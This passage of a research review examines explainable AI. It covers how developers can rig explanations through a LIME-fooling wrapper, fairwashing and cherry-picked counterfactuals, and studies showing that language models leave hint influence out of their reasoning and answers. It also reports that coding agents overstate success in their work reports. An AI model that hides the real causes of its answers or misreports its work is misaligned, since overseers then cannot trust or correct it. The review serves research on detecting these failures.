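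Explanations also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found different attributions for such models even though it used SHAP for all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests that would treat this difference as a fault in the explanation method, on the assumption that models that make the same decisions must reason in the same way. That assumption looks wrong. In the fleet where hot engines always have many hours, one aid could use vibration and temperature, and another could use vibration and hours. They would agree on every engine, but accurate explanations of them should differ.

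Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if two inputs are strongly correlated, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed can reverse their order in a ranking of importance. For example, a lender's model might rely on income after one training run and on the debt-to-income ratio after the next. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models, which cuts reversals to below 1% but reports some inputs as tied.

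Caraker and colleagues are independent researchers, and their work is a preprint. They checked their proofs with software, but this confirms only that the theorems follow from the assumptions. Their remedy, averaging over 25 models, makes sense if a bank wants to know what generally predicts default. It doesn't help a rejected applicant, who is entitled to know how the lender assessed her, because the average doesn't describe the model the lender used.

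### Manipulated explanations

A dishonest developer can exploit these methods. Many of the altered copies that LIME tests look unlike any real case, and Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that takes advantage of this. The attack adds a wrapper to a classifier. The wrapper gives the classifier's usual answers on real cases and different answers on inputs that look like altered copies. A lender could use race to decide about real applicants and a harmless factor to decide about LIME's copies, and LIME would report the harmless factor.

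Aïvodji and colleagues showed another method, which they called *fairwashing*. A company with an unfair model produces readable models that imitate it closely but are much fairer, then presents one of them as the explanation. A fidelity test might not catch this, since the imitation can agree with the original in most cases but differ in those where the original is unfair.

A company can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to give. Several counterfactuals can be valid for one decision, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considers how someone might select among them. If a lender's model would have approved an applicant with either a higher income or a different race, the lender could mention only the income. Testing that one statement would reveal nothing wrong, so an auditor needs to be able to run the model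 herself, preferably on real applications as well as altered ones.

### What attributions can't tell you

In the examples so far, somebody computed an attribution badly, chose it selectively or tampered with the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that even a correctly computed attribution can fail to answer the questions people use it for, such as whether raising an input would raise the score, or whether the model responds to that input at all.

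The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference from the baseline, as Shapley values do. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, it gives each one the number it would get in a model of its own.

Suppose two aids use only vibration, measured on a continuous scale, and both give the left engine a score of 0.7 and the average engine 0.1. Vibration must then get an attribution of 0.6 in both. But around the left engine's present reading, one aid's score rises as vibration increases, while the other's falls, perhaps because it treats extreme readings as a sign of a broken sensor. A mechanic therefore can't tell from the attribution whether slightly less vibration would lower the score.

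Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any such pair of behaviours if the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of the two behaviours a model has. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance of recognising one behaviour and sensitivity the chance of recognising the other, each in the worst case. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so reading the attribution is guaranteed to do no better than guessing.

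A worst-case result might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and a related method sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to the level of guessing on the images.

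The theorem assumes inputs with many possible values, so it doesn't cover the toy aid's yes-or-no readings, but a similar mistake is possible there. With the right engine as the baseline, the left engine's temperature had a Shapley value of 0, yet a normal temperature would have reversed the recommendation. Bilodeau and colleagues found that researchers in a study of cancer trials had made the same inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

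They propose deciding on the question first, then running the model enough times to answer it. For example, a tester may want to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model's output. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect over 90% of the time, without false alarms. That many runs is practical for a small model but takes a lot of computation for a large one.

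Giving credit to groups of inputs may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to groups can succeed. In the toy case, a single score of 0.6 for "vibration and temperature together" correctly predicts what happens when both become normal, though it isn't meant to show how much either matters alone.

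### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation could replace the model if it matched it in every case. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and a person who relies on it can't tell where. She concludes that courts, hospitals and others with similar responsibilities should use models that people can read directly. Phillips and colleagues note that Rudin believes these models can often predict just as well as opaque ones, though many researchers assume they are less accurate.

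The toy aid supports her view. The rule "Inspect when vibration and temperature are high" matches all eight of its decisions, so the airline could use it instead of the formula.

One reply is that an explanation can be wrong in some cases and still be right about the one at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and they expect that nobody will find a perfectly faithful one. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, so that people can use it where it is faithful enough. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help the planner much until somebody has measured faithfulness for engines like hers.

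Rudin's argument also applies better to surrogates than to counterfactuals. The counterfactual "If vibration had been normal, the aid would not have recommended an inspection" isn't meant to imitate the whole model, and anyone with access to the aid can check it by running the aid once. It isn't wrong anywhere, though it may leave out something important.

Readable models can also fail to give good explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Researchers once made that claim for attention, a mechanism in language models that gives words different weights, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights show what the model relies on. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a decision tree that has to learn whether one number is larger than another, such as the left engine's vibration and the right's. The tree breaks this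 comparison into a series of separate tests. Each test is readable, but a person may never notice that the tree is comparing the engines.

Rudin's argument seems strongest where a model has a few dozen meaningful inputs, as the maintenance aid probably does. The airline should at least ask the vendor to show that a readable model would miss more faults. Readable models are much harder to build for photographs and long documents, where separate explanations have also done worst in tests.

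### When is a rationalisation good enough?

Sheh and Monteath think that the need for accuracy depends on what the explanation is for. Besides the source of the information, they classify explanations by what they cover, along two dimensions:

- *Depth* is how far back it goes. An *attribute* explanation covers the inputs to the decision, such as "vibration was high". A *model* explanation also covers how the system came to treat them that way, such as "in the training records, most engines with this drift had a worn bearing".
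- *Scope* is how widely it applies. A *justification* concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, while a *teaching* explanation helps people understand the system more generally, for instance by showing how far vibration would have to fall before the aid changed its advice.

An attribute explanation may only identify the inputs that mattered, as a saliency map or a list of Shapley values does, or it may also show how the system used them, as a decision tree can.

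Sheh and Monteath would let a service robot give a rationalisation that fits what its user sees, but for accident investigation and legal compliance they want an explanation that gives the true reason in full depth. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, investigators need to know what in its training led to the mistake, because that may show where the system will repeat it. Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution in using a system for this kind of work if it can't provide such explanations.

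Their argument about robots depends on the user never relying on the explanation outside the situations it fits. They admit that the only way to find where a rationalisation stops matching the system is to keep testing it, and a user at home won't do that. The robot's owner may also be hurt in an accident, and an investigator will then want the true reason for the same behaviour. The robot should therefore keep an accurate record even if it gives its owner a simpler explanation.

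The maintenance planner, who is neither a casual user nor an investigator, can't safely accept a rationalisation. If she hears that the left engine is nearly due for an overhaul, she may postpone the inspection until then.

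## Can a language model explain its own decisions accurately?

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The model replies in ordinary sentences, and nobody has to choose a baseline or fit a surrogate. The reply is a *self-explanation*, the model's account of why it gave an answer or took an action. People also explain their choices this way, and they can sincerely give the wrong reasons.

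Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour changed for reasons they couldn't report. In one, by Valins and Ray, people afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up for slides that warned of an electric shock, but not for slides of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who thought the sounds were just noise. Yet their answers about how frightened they were of snakes didn't change. In another experiment, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Their opinions shifted towards what they had written, but they reported that they had held the new opinion a week earlier.

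Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that when people give reasons for a choice, they often don't consult a memory of how they made it. They judge what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that. People's accounts are therefore correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't. Even a correct account doesn't show that the person observed her own thinking.

A language model could easily work the same way, because it has learned from a lot of text in which people give reasons. If the planner asks why the model recommended inspecting the left engine, it can write the reason an engineer would give, whether or not that reason led to the recommendation.

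### Reasoning, explanations and work reports

Suppose the airline replaces its maintenance aid with a language model that reads the engine records and can also book hangars. The planner might see three kinds of text from it:

- *Reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, is what the model writes before it reaches an answer.
- A *requested explanation* is its reply when she asks, "Why the left engine?"
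- A *work report* describes what it has done, such as "I compared twenty flights and booked the hangar for tomorrow."

Requested explanations and work reports are explanations in the National Academies sense, but reasoning is not, because it comes before the answer and can help produce it. People often read reasoning as an explanation all the same.

Researchers test a model's reasoning, requested explanations and work reports in different ways. They can edit the reasoning a model writes before answering and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. According to Young's summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (2026), how far the reasoning determined the answer varied substantially between tasks. To test an explanation requested after the answer, researchers have to change something in the original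 question and see whether the explanation accounts for the effect, because editing the explanation can't change an answer already given. They can check a work report against the log of what the model did.

Reasoning can also be *post-hoc* in a further sense, when it justifies an answer the model has already settled on but not yet stated. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) showed that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its *activations*, the numbers inside the network, before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a wrong answer, the model changed its answer and wrote reasoning to support the new one. This reasoning sometimes contained invented facts, sometimes reached a conclusion that didn't follow from the facts it gave, and often did both.

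*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared a model's reasoning with and without a cue that suggested an answer, counting how many steps affected the outcome in 100 examples. The cue drastically reduced this number, even in the 37 examples where the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. The number hardly changed in the five examples where the model resisted the cue, but five is too few to conclude much from.

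Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. Defending the same answer to two contradictory questions can be a sign of it. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether the left engine vibrates more than the right, and yes again when asked whether the right vibrates more than the left, with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithfulness on standard test questions without planted cues. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

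### The hint test

To judge whether an account leaves out a cause, researchers have to know what the cause was. The hint test solves this by supplying one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
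4. Count how many of its accounts mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. They found that these features influenced the models' answers but did not appear in the models' reasoning.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to two models trained to write long reasoning. It used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer that the model had supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. In a related experiment, training increased the models' use of hints that earned them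 rewards, but they mentioned using these hints in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint led to the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given a particular answer before, doing so 35.5% of the time.

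These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. One classifier might count a passing mention of the professor, while another counts only text that presents the professor's opinion as a reason. Small differences between models, or between results from different years, may therefore reflect the classifier more than the models.

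A planner may read only a model's final answer, with its short justification, and not the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to that hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
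| reasoning only | 55.4% |
| final answer only | 0.5% |
| neither | 11.8% |

A model may mention the hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5% of its cases here, words referring to the hint appeared only in the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used such words in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its 819 hint-led answers.

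Some of this gap probably comes from the method. The search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can turn up in reasoning about something else, and reasoning is usually much longer than the final answer. But this seems unlikely to explain a rate of zero in 819 answers. Young suggests that training may be responsible. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave the hint out of that answer, where it would look suspicious. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis.

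The hint test has become less informative for the strongest models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test works only when a hint changes the answer, which happens less often as models improve. A model that ignores the hint has no influence to report, but this doesn't show that its explanations have become more accurate.

A model's reasoning can help an overseer notice misbehaviour even when it doesn't fully match the model's computation. Researchers call this *monitorability*. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable.

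### Asking for the reason afterwards

Most hint tests examine reasoning, so they don't directly measure the accuracy of requested explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) had models answer questions and then, in a separate turn, asked them to explain their answers. Each question included the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong.

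The models answered each of 2,116 questions with and without the expert's opinion. Without it, they chose the wrong option the expert favored about 22% of the time. For the three models in the main analysis, the opinion raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. But three of the four models tested gave the opinion as a reason in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

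These rates are far below those for reasoning, but the comparison isn't fair. The models in Eftekharizadeh's main analysis were small (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), and the prompt supplied the first word of their explanation: "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Larger models or a more open question might give higher rates.

A model's explanation could depend on the expert's opinion without mentioning the expert. Eftekharizadeh looked for this dependence in the models' activations. In the most promising case, a pattern in the activations almost perfectly predicted which option the expert had named (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and editing the activations along that pattern had the largest effect in the study. However, editing along a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, produced 61 to 76% of that effect. Most of the effect therefore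 seems to have come from the editing itself.

A fourth model passed one of these tests, but that test compared edits of different sizes, which could also explain the result. The experiments show that the planner wouldn't find the real cause in the text, but Eftekharizadeh concludes that they don't establish whether the explanations use it internally.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed the model's own reasoning instead of the question. They inserted a rationale that led the model to leave an expected item off a list, then asked it, in 30,000 cases, why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted rationale and presented it as the model's own. As the title indicates, the models tended not to disclose it. The standard for disclosure was strict, so some replies that hinted at the real reason may have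 counted as failures.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The hint test shows that an explanation has left something out, but not how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attempts to observe the computation directly and compare it with the model's explanation. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit. The two then combined to give 95.

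When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that this explanation didn't match the model's calculation because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating during training. The mismatch closely resembles what Nisbett and Wilson described in people, since the model gave a plausible method instead of the one it had used.

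The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the sum, because anyone can check that 95 is right with the school method. But it could seriously mislead an engineer trying to predict the model's mistakes, because she would look for errors in carrying and overlook errors in the estimate.

The explanations were sometimes accurate. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its reasoning included the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the network. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

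In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found what looks like a different procedure in three mid-sized models. These models represented numbers along a spiral and added them by manipulating it, much like turning the hands of a clock. Both procedures differ from the method taught in school. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models differ and each research method may have detected only part of the calculation.

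Researchers can't yet check everyday explanations in this way. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Analysing a prompt of only a few dozen words took several hours of human effort, and the maintenance records for one engine could run to thousands of words.

### Do self-explanations help predict what a model will do?

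The planner may still learn something about the model from an explanation that misses some causes. For instance, if the explanation includes rising vibration, she may correctly guess what the model would recommend for another engine whose vibration is steady. Mayne and colleagues designed a test based on this kind of prediction.

The researchers gave a model a case, such as a description of a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. A second model, the *predictor*, then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases came from the same real datasets and differed from the original in at most two facts, so they avoided the unnatural combinations that random changes can produce.

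Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

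The average gains for 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Gains also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6%, and a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

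These gains could come from plausibility alone. A predictor that reads "high cholesterol raises the risk" might do better simply because most models, and most doctors, treat cholesterol that way. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. They adapted this test from work by Binder and colleagues on *introspection*, a model's access to information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have.

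| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than the other model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger, and the differences were statistically significant. Part of the advantage could come from a model having its own written reasoning to draw on, but the Gemma 3 models wrote none and still had a small advantage. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves.

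However, the advantage is small, since 88% to 95% of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model could supply, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. The remaining 5% to 12% is evidence against the strongest version of their view, that introspection contributes nothing.

Mayne and colleagues called an explanation *highly misleading* if it led all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. This happened about 6 to 9% of the time with the leading companies' models and up to 15% with the smallest ones. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places,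 it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

These results may be consistent with the hint tests if models mostly report plausible causes. Readers expect cholesterol and age to affect a prediction about a patient, but they wouldn't accept an answer obtained without permission as a good reason for a decision. Models should therefore do fairly well on the patients and badly on the hints. This account fits less well with the finding that, when models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, although both are obvious influences on income. Changes in race, sex or age made little difference.

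Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the model explained itself before or after answering, so some explanations could have influenced the answers. The predictors were language models, which may use explanations differently than people do. A self-explanation is probably worth reading for a planner who wants to anticipate the model's next recommendation, but she shouldn't rely on it as the full reason for the current one.

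### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also train models to give more faithful explanations. Correct explanations to train on are hard to find, because nobody knows the true reason for most answers. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a feature attribution method to construct one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, then trained models on them. The training made the models' explanations more faithful on all three classification tasks they tested. Longer explanations and explanations on tasks outside the training also showed signs of improvement.

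A model trained this way can be only as accurate as the attributions it learned from. If they attribute a decision to a reading that the model doesn't use, the model will learn to name that reading. Doi and colleagues call their training examples "pseudo-faithful" for this reason. Testing the model with a different method, such as Mayne's predictions, would help show whether it had learned to describe itself or only to imitate the attributions.

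*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes another approach. After answering, the model writes a report on its answer, called a confession, which is rewarded separately. In ordinary training, a model that admits to a shortcut may lose the reward for its answer, so training can teach it to hide the shortcut. With a separate reward for the confession, admitting the shortcut doesn't have to reduce the model's reward.

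Training can reward a model for confessing honestly only where a person or another program can find out what the model actually did. That is feasible if the model skipped a required test, because the omission will be visible in the log. It is much harder if an expert's opinion changed the answer without leaving any trace in the text. Admitting to a broken rule is also a narrower task than explaining a decision. The maintenance model could truthfully confess that it had looked at only ten flights instead of twenty, and the planner would still not know why it chose the left engine.

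Mayne and colleagues list confessions as one of several recent methods for training models to describe internal information more accurately. They think this training may also make explanations more faithful, but nobody has yet shown this.

### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent's report of what it did should be easier to get right than a model's explanation of why it gave an answer. The cause of an answer may lie in activations that nobody can interpret, but an agent's commands and their results are recorded in writing, which both the agent and an auditor can usually read.

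Coding agents often make claims about their work that the records don't support. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had given to software developers in real projects, and compared the claims with the records. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

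Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one agent had to repair a program that couldn't find its database tables. It added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. But the code skipped every instruction because each one began with a comment, so the user got the same errors.

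Much of the work behind such claims is real. In another case, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project. In a third, the agent described a live system as "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health check, though real, was for the previous version. The airline's agent could similarly report that it had booked a hangar for the left engine's inspection and quote a valid confirmation number from a different aircraft's booking.

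About 12% of the claims were faulty technical explanations. In one case, an agent was investigating why an app produced no sound. A helper agent had suggested that a particular component might not be receiving audio, and the final report gave this as the established cause, although nothing in the record had ruled out the other components. Similarly, a planner who read "the bearing is worn" in a report would be reading an unconfirmed guess if the agent's only evidence was a list of possible causes.

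The developers in this dataset chose to share records of their public projects, so the 37% may not apply to other companies or other kinds of work. The 339 claims also come only from mistakes users noticed. Sorting these out took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded activity, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

Yang and colleagues then built a program, based on GPT-6 Astra, that checks each claim in a report against the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers measured accuracy against their own annotations, and they acknowledge that the detector may share some of the errors in those annotations.

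A report can also be true and omit what its reader most needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, studied this by asking questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks, such as which tests had failed and what risks remained. A language model answered from different sources of information:

| Source of the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| the agent's reports | 52.0% |
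| everything shown on the terminal screen | 73.6% |
| the full record | 92.7% |
| the agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

One agent had noticed that, after certain users changed their passwords, opening the site on another device could cause a server error instead of logging them out, but its reports didn't convey this. The agent could probably have described the problem if asked, but a supervisor who had read only the reports would have had no reason to ask.

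A report can't usefully answer all 4,799 of Xu's questions, so some gap is not a fault. But the gap was still about 36 percentage points for the questions that two language models both judged relevant to supervision. It was also about 35 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the agent had fixed the problem, so the agent's success didn't mean the supervisor was well informed.

Reports can improve without getting longer. When Xu and colleagues had a model use the full record to rewrite the reports at the same length, the share of correct answers rose by about eight points. Just mentioning an event that the original had covered too thinly made no detectable difference, but adding the evidence behind it raised the score by about 19 points compared with the mention alone.

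Yang and colleagues recommend that a report name the version it concerns, the conditions of any check, the record that supports each claim and what has not been checked. A report to the planner might read, "Hangar 2 is booked for the left engine of this aircraft, confirmation attached. I have not checked whether a mechanic is available." This is slightly longer than "All arranged", but she would know to call the mechanics. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

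## Do explanations improve the decisions people make with AI?

An explanation improves the planner's decisions if it leads her to follow more of the aid's good advice or reject more of its bad advice. It can be accurate, short and easy to understand without doing either.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Suppose the aid names the most likely fault in each of 100 engines and is correct for 80 of them. If the planner always follows it, she will also be correct for 80. She can do better only by setting aside some of its answers and working out those faults herself. Suppose she is correct for 60% of the engines she works out herself, and some of those correct answers are the same as the aid's.

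| What she does | Right answers she keeps | Right after working it out herself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows every answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| sets aside 10 wrong answers and 4 right ones | 76 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | 84.4 |
| sets aside 14 answers at random | 68.8 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | 77.2 |

Good explanations could take her from 80 to 84.4. Explanations that only persuade her to follow every answer leave her at 80, so they would make her decisions worse if the aid's confidence level alone had already got her to 84.4. General scepticism doesn't help either, because she would be rejecting answers at random, and most of them are right.

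If she sets aside r right answers and w wrong ones, she gains only when

0.6 × (r + w) > r

She has to reject more than two wrong answers for every three right ones she rejects. If she were better at finding faults herself, she could reject more right answers without ending up worse off.

Besides overreliance on wrong advice, researchers often report *underreliance*, the share of right advice that people reject. In the second row of the table, overreliance is 50% and underreliance is 5%. Both rates are needed, since a planner who ignored the aid completely would have no overreliance.

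The result also depends on what the team's score is compared with. A score of 84.4 is much better than the planner's 60% without help, but most of that gain comes from the advice. The team also shows *complementary performance*, which means it does better than both the person alone and the AI system alone. This doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the planner might have scored the same with the advice alone. A study has to include that condition to measure what the explanations added.

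### Good decisions and lucky ones

It can be unfair to judge a person's reliance on an AI system by whether its advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this *outcome-graded* reliance and gives the example of two loan applications with identical details and the same prediction that the borrower will repay. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this measure, following the AI system was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

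They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if a person follows the AI system whenever it is expected to do better than she would. If the planner follows an aid with an excellent record on bearings and it turns out to be wrong, she still made a reasonable choice. This standard is difficult to apply because someone has to estimate how well the planner and the aid would each do on that kind of engine.

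Fok and Weld also show that people can rely on an AI system perfectly and still get poor results. Suppose an image classifier is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Two people accept every right answer and work out the rest themselves. One of them is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so their final scores are

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

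Reliance measures can show why a team did well or badly, but the accuracy of the final decisions matters more.

### Explanations compared with a confidence level

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI systems in those studies were much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists one on detecting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI system 87.0%, and people with the system 74.6%. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the system more often will raise their score, including an explanation with no useful content.

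Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Each participant classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition, and they found out after every answer whether they were right. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but not by simply copying the system.

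Some participants worked alone. Others saw the system's recommendation and confidence level, with or without an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system alone 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant change (p = 0.24). On the book reviews and logic questions, people with the system also did better than either alone in every condition, but explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

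The averages combined two opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions. Explaining the recommendation helped people when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of its mistakes on books obvious and may then have learned to rely on it less.

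They also tried an *adaptive* explanation. When the system was confident, it explained only its recommendation. When it was less confident, it also highlighted evidence for the other answer. People then agreed with the system less often in uncertain cases, as intended, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Someone who doubts the advice still has to find the right answer, which is the 60% in the planner's case. Explanations prepared by an expert didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence level alone either.

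The experiment used language models that are now old, and its participants were crowd workers doing short tasks. Its design still matters because it separated the value of the explanation from the value of the advice.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

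Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI system was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for both, illustrate this:

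| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust an AI system's advice. If so, people who are bad at the task need the advice most but are least able to tell when it is wrong.

Neither explanations from the AI system nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less emphasis on both. The result is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems, because the analysis compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks and participants. Those differences could easily obscure a modest benefit.

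Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared explained AI advice with unexplained advice. The analysis covered 27 articles on tasks where people chose between set options, and this comparison included 7,706 participants. Adding explanations to the advice improved performance slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not differ significantly in how much they helped.

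### Do people need to see the outcome?

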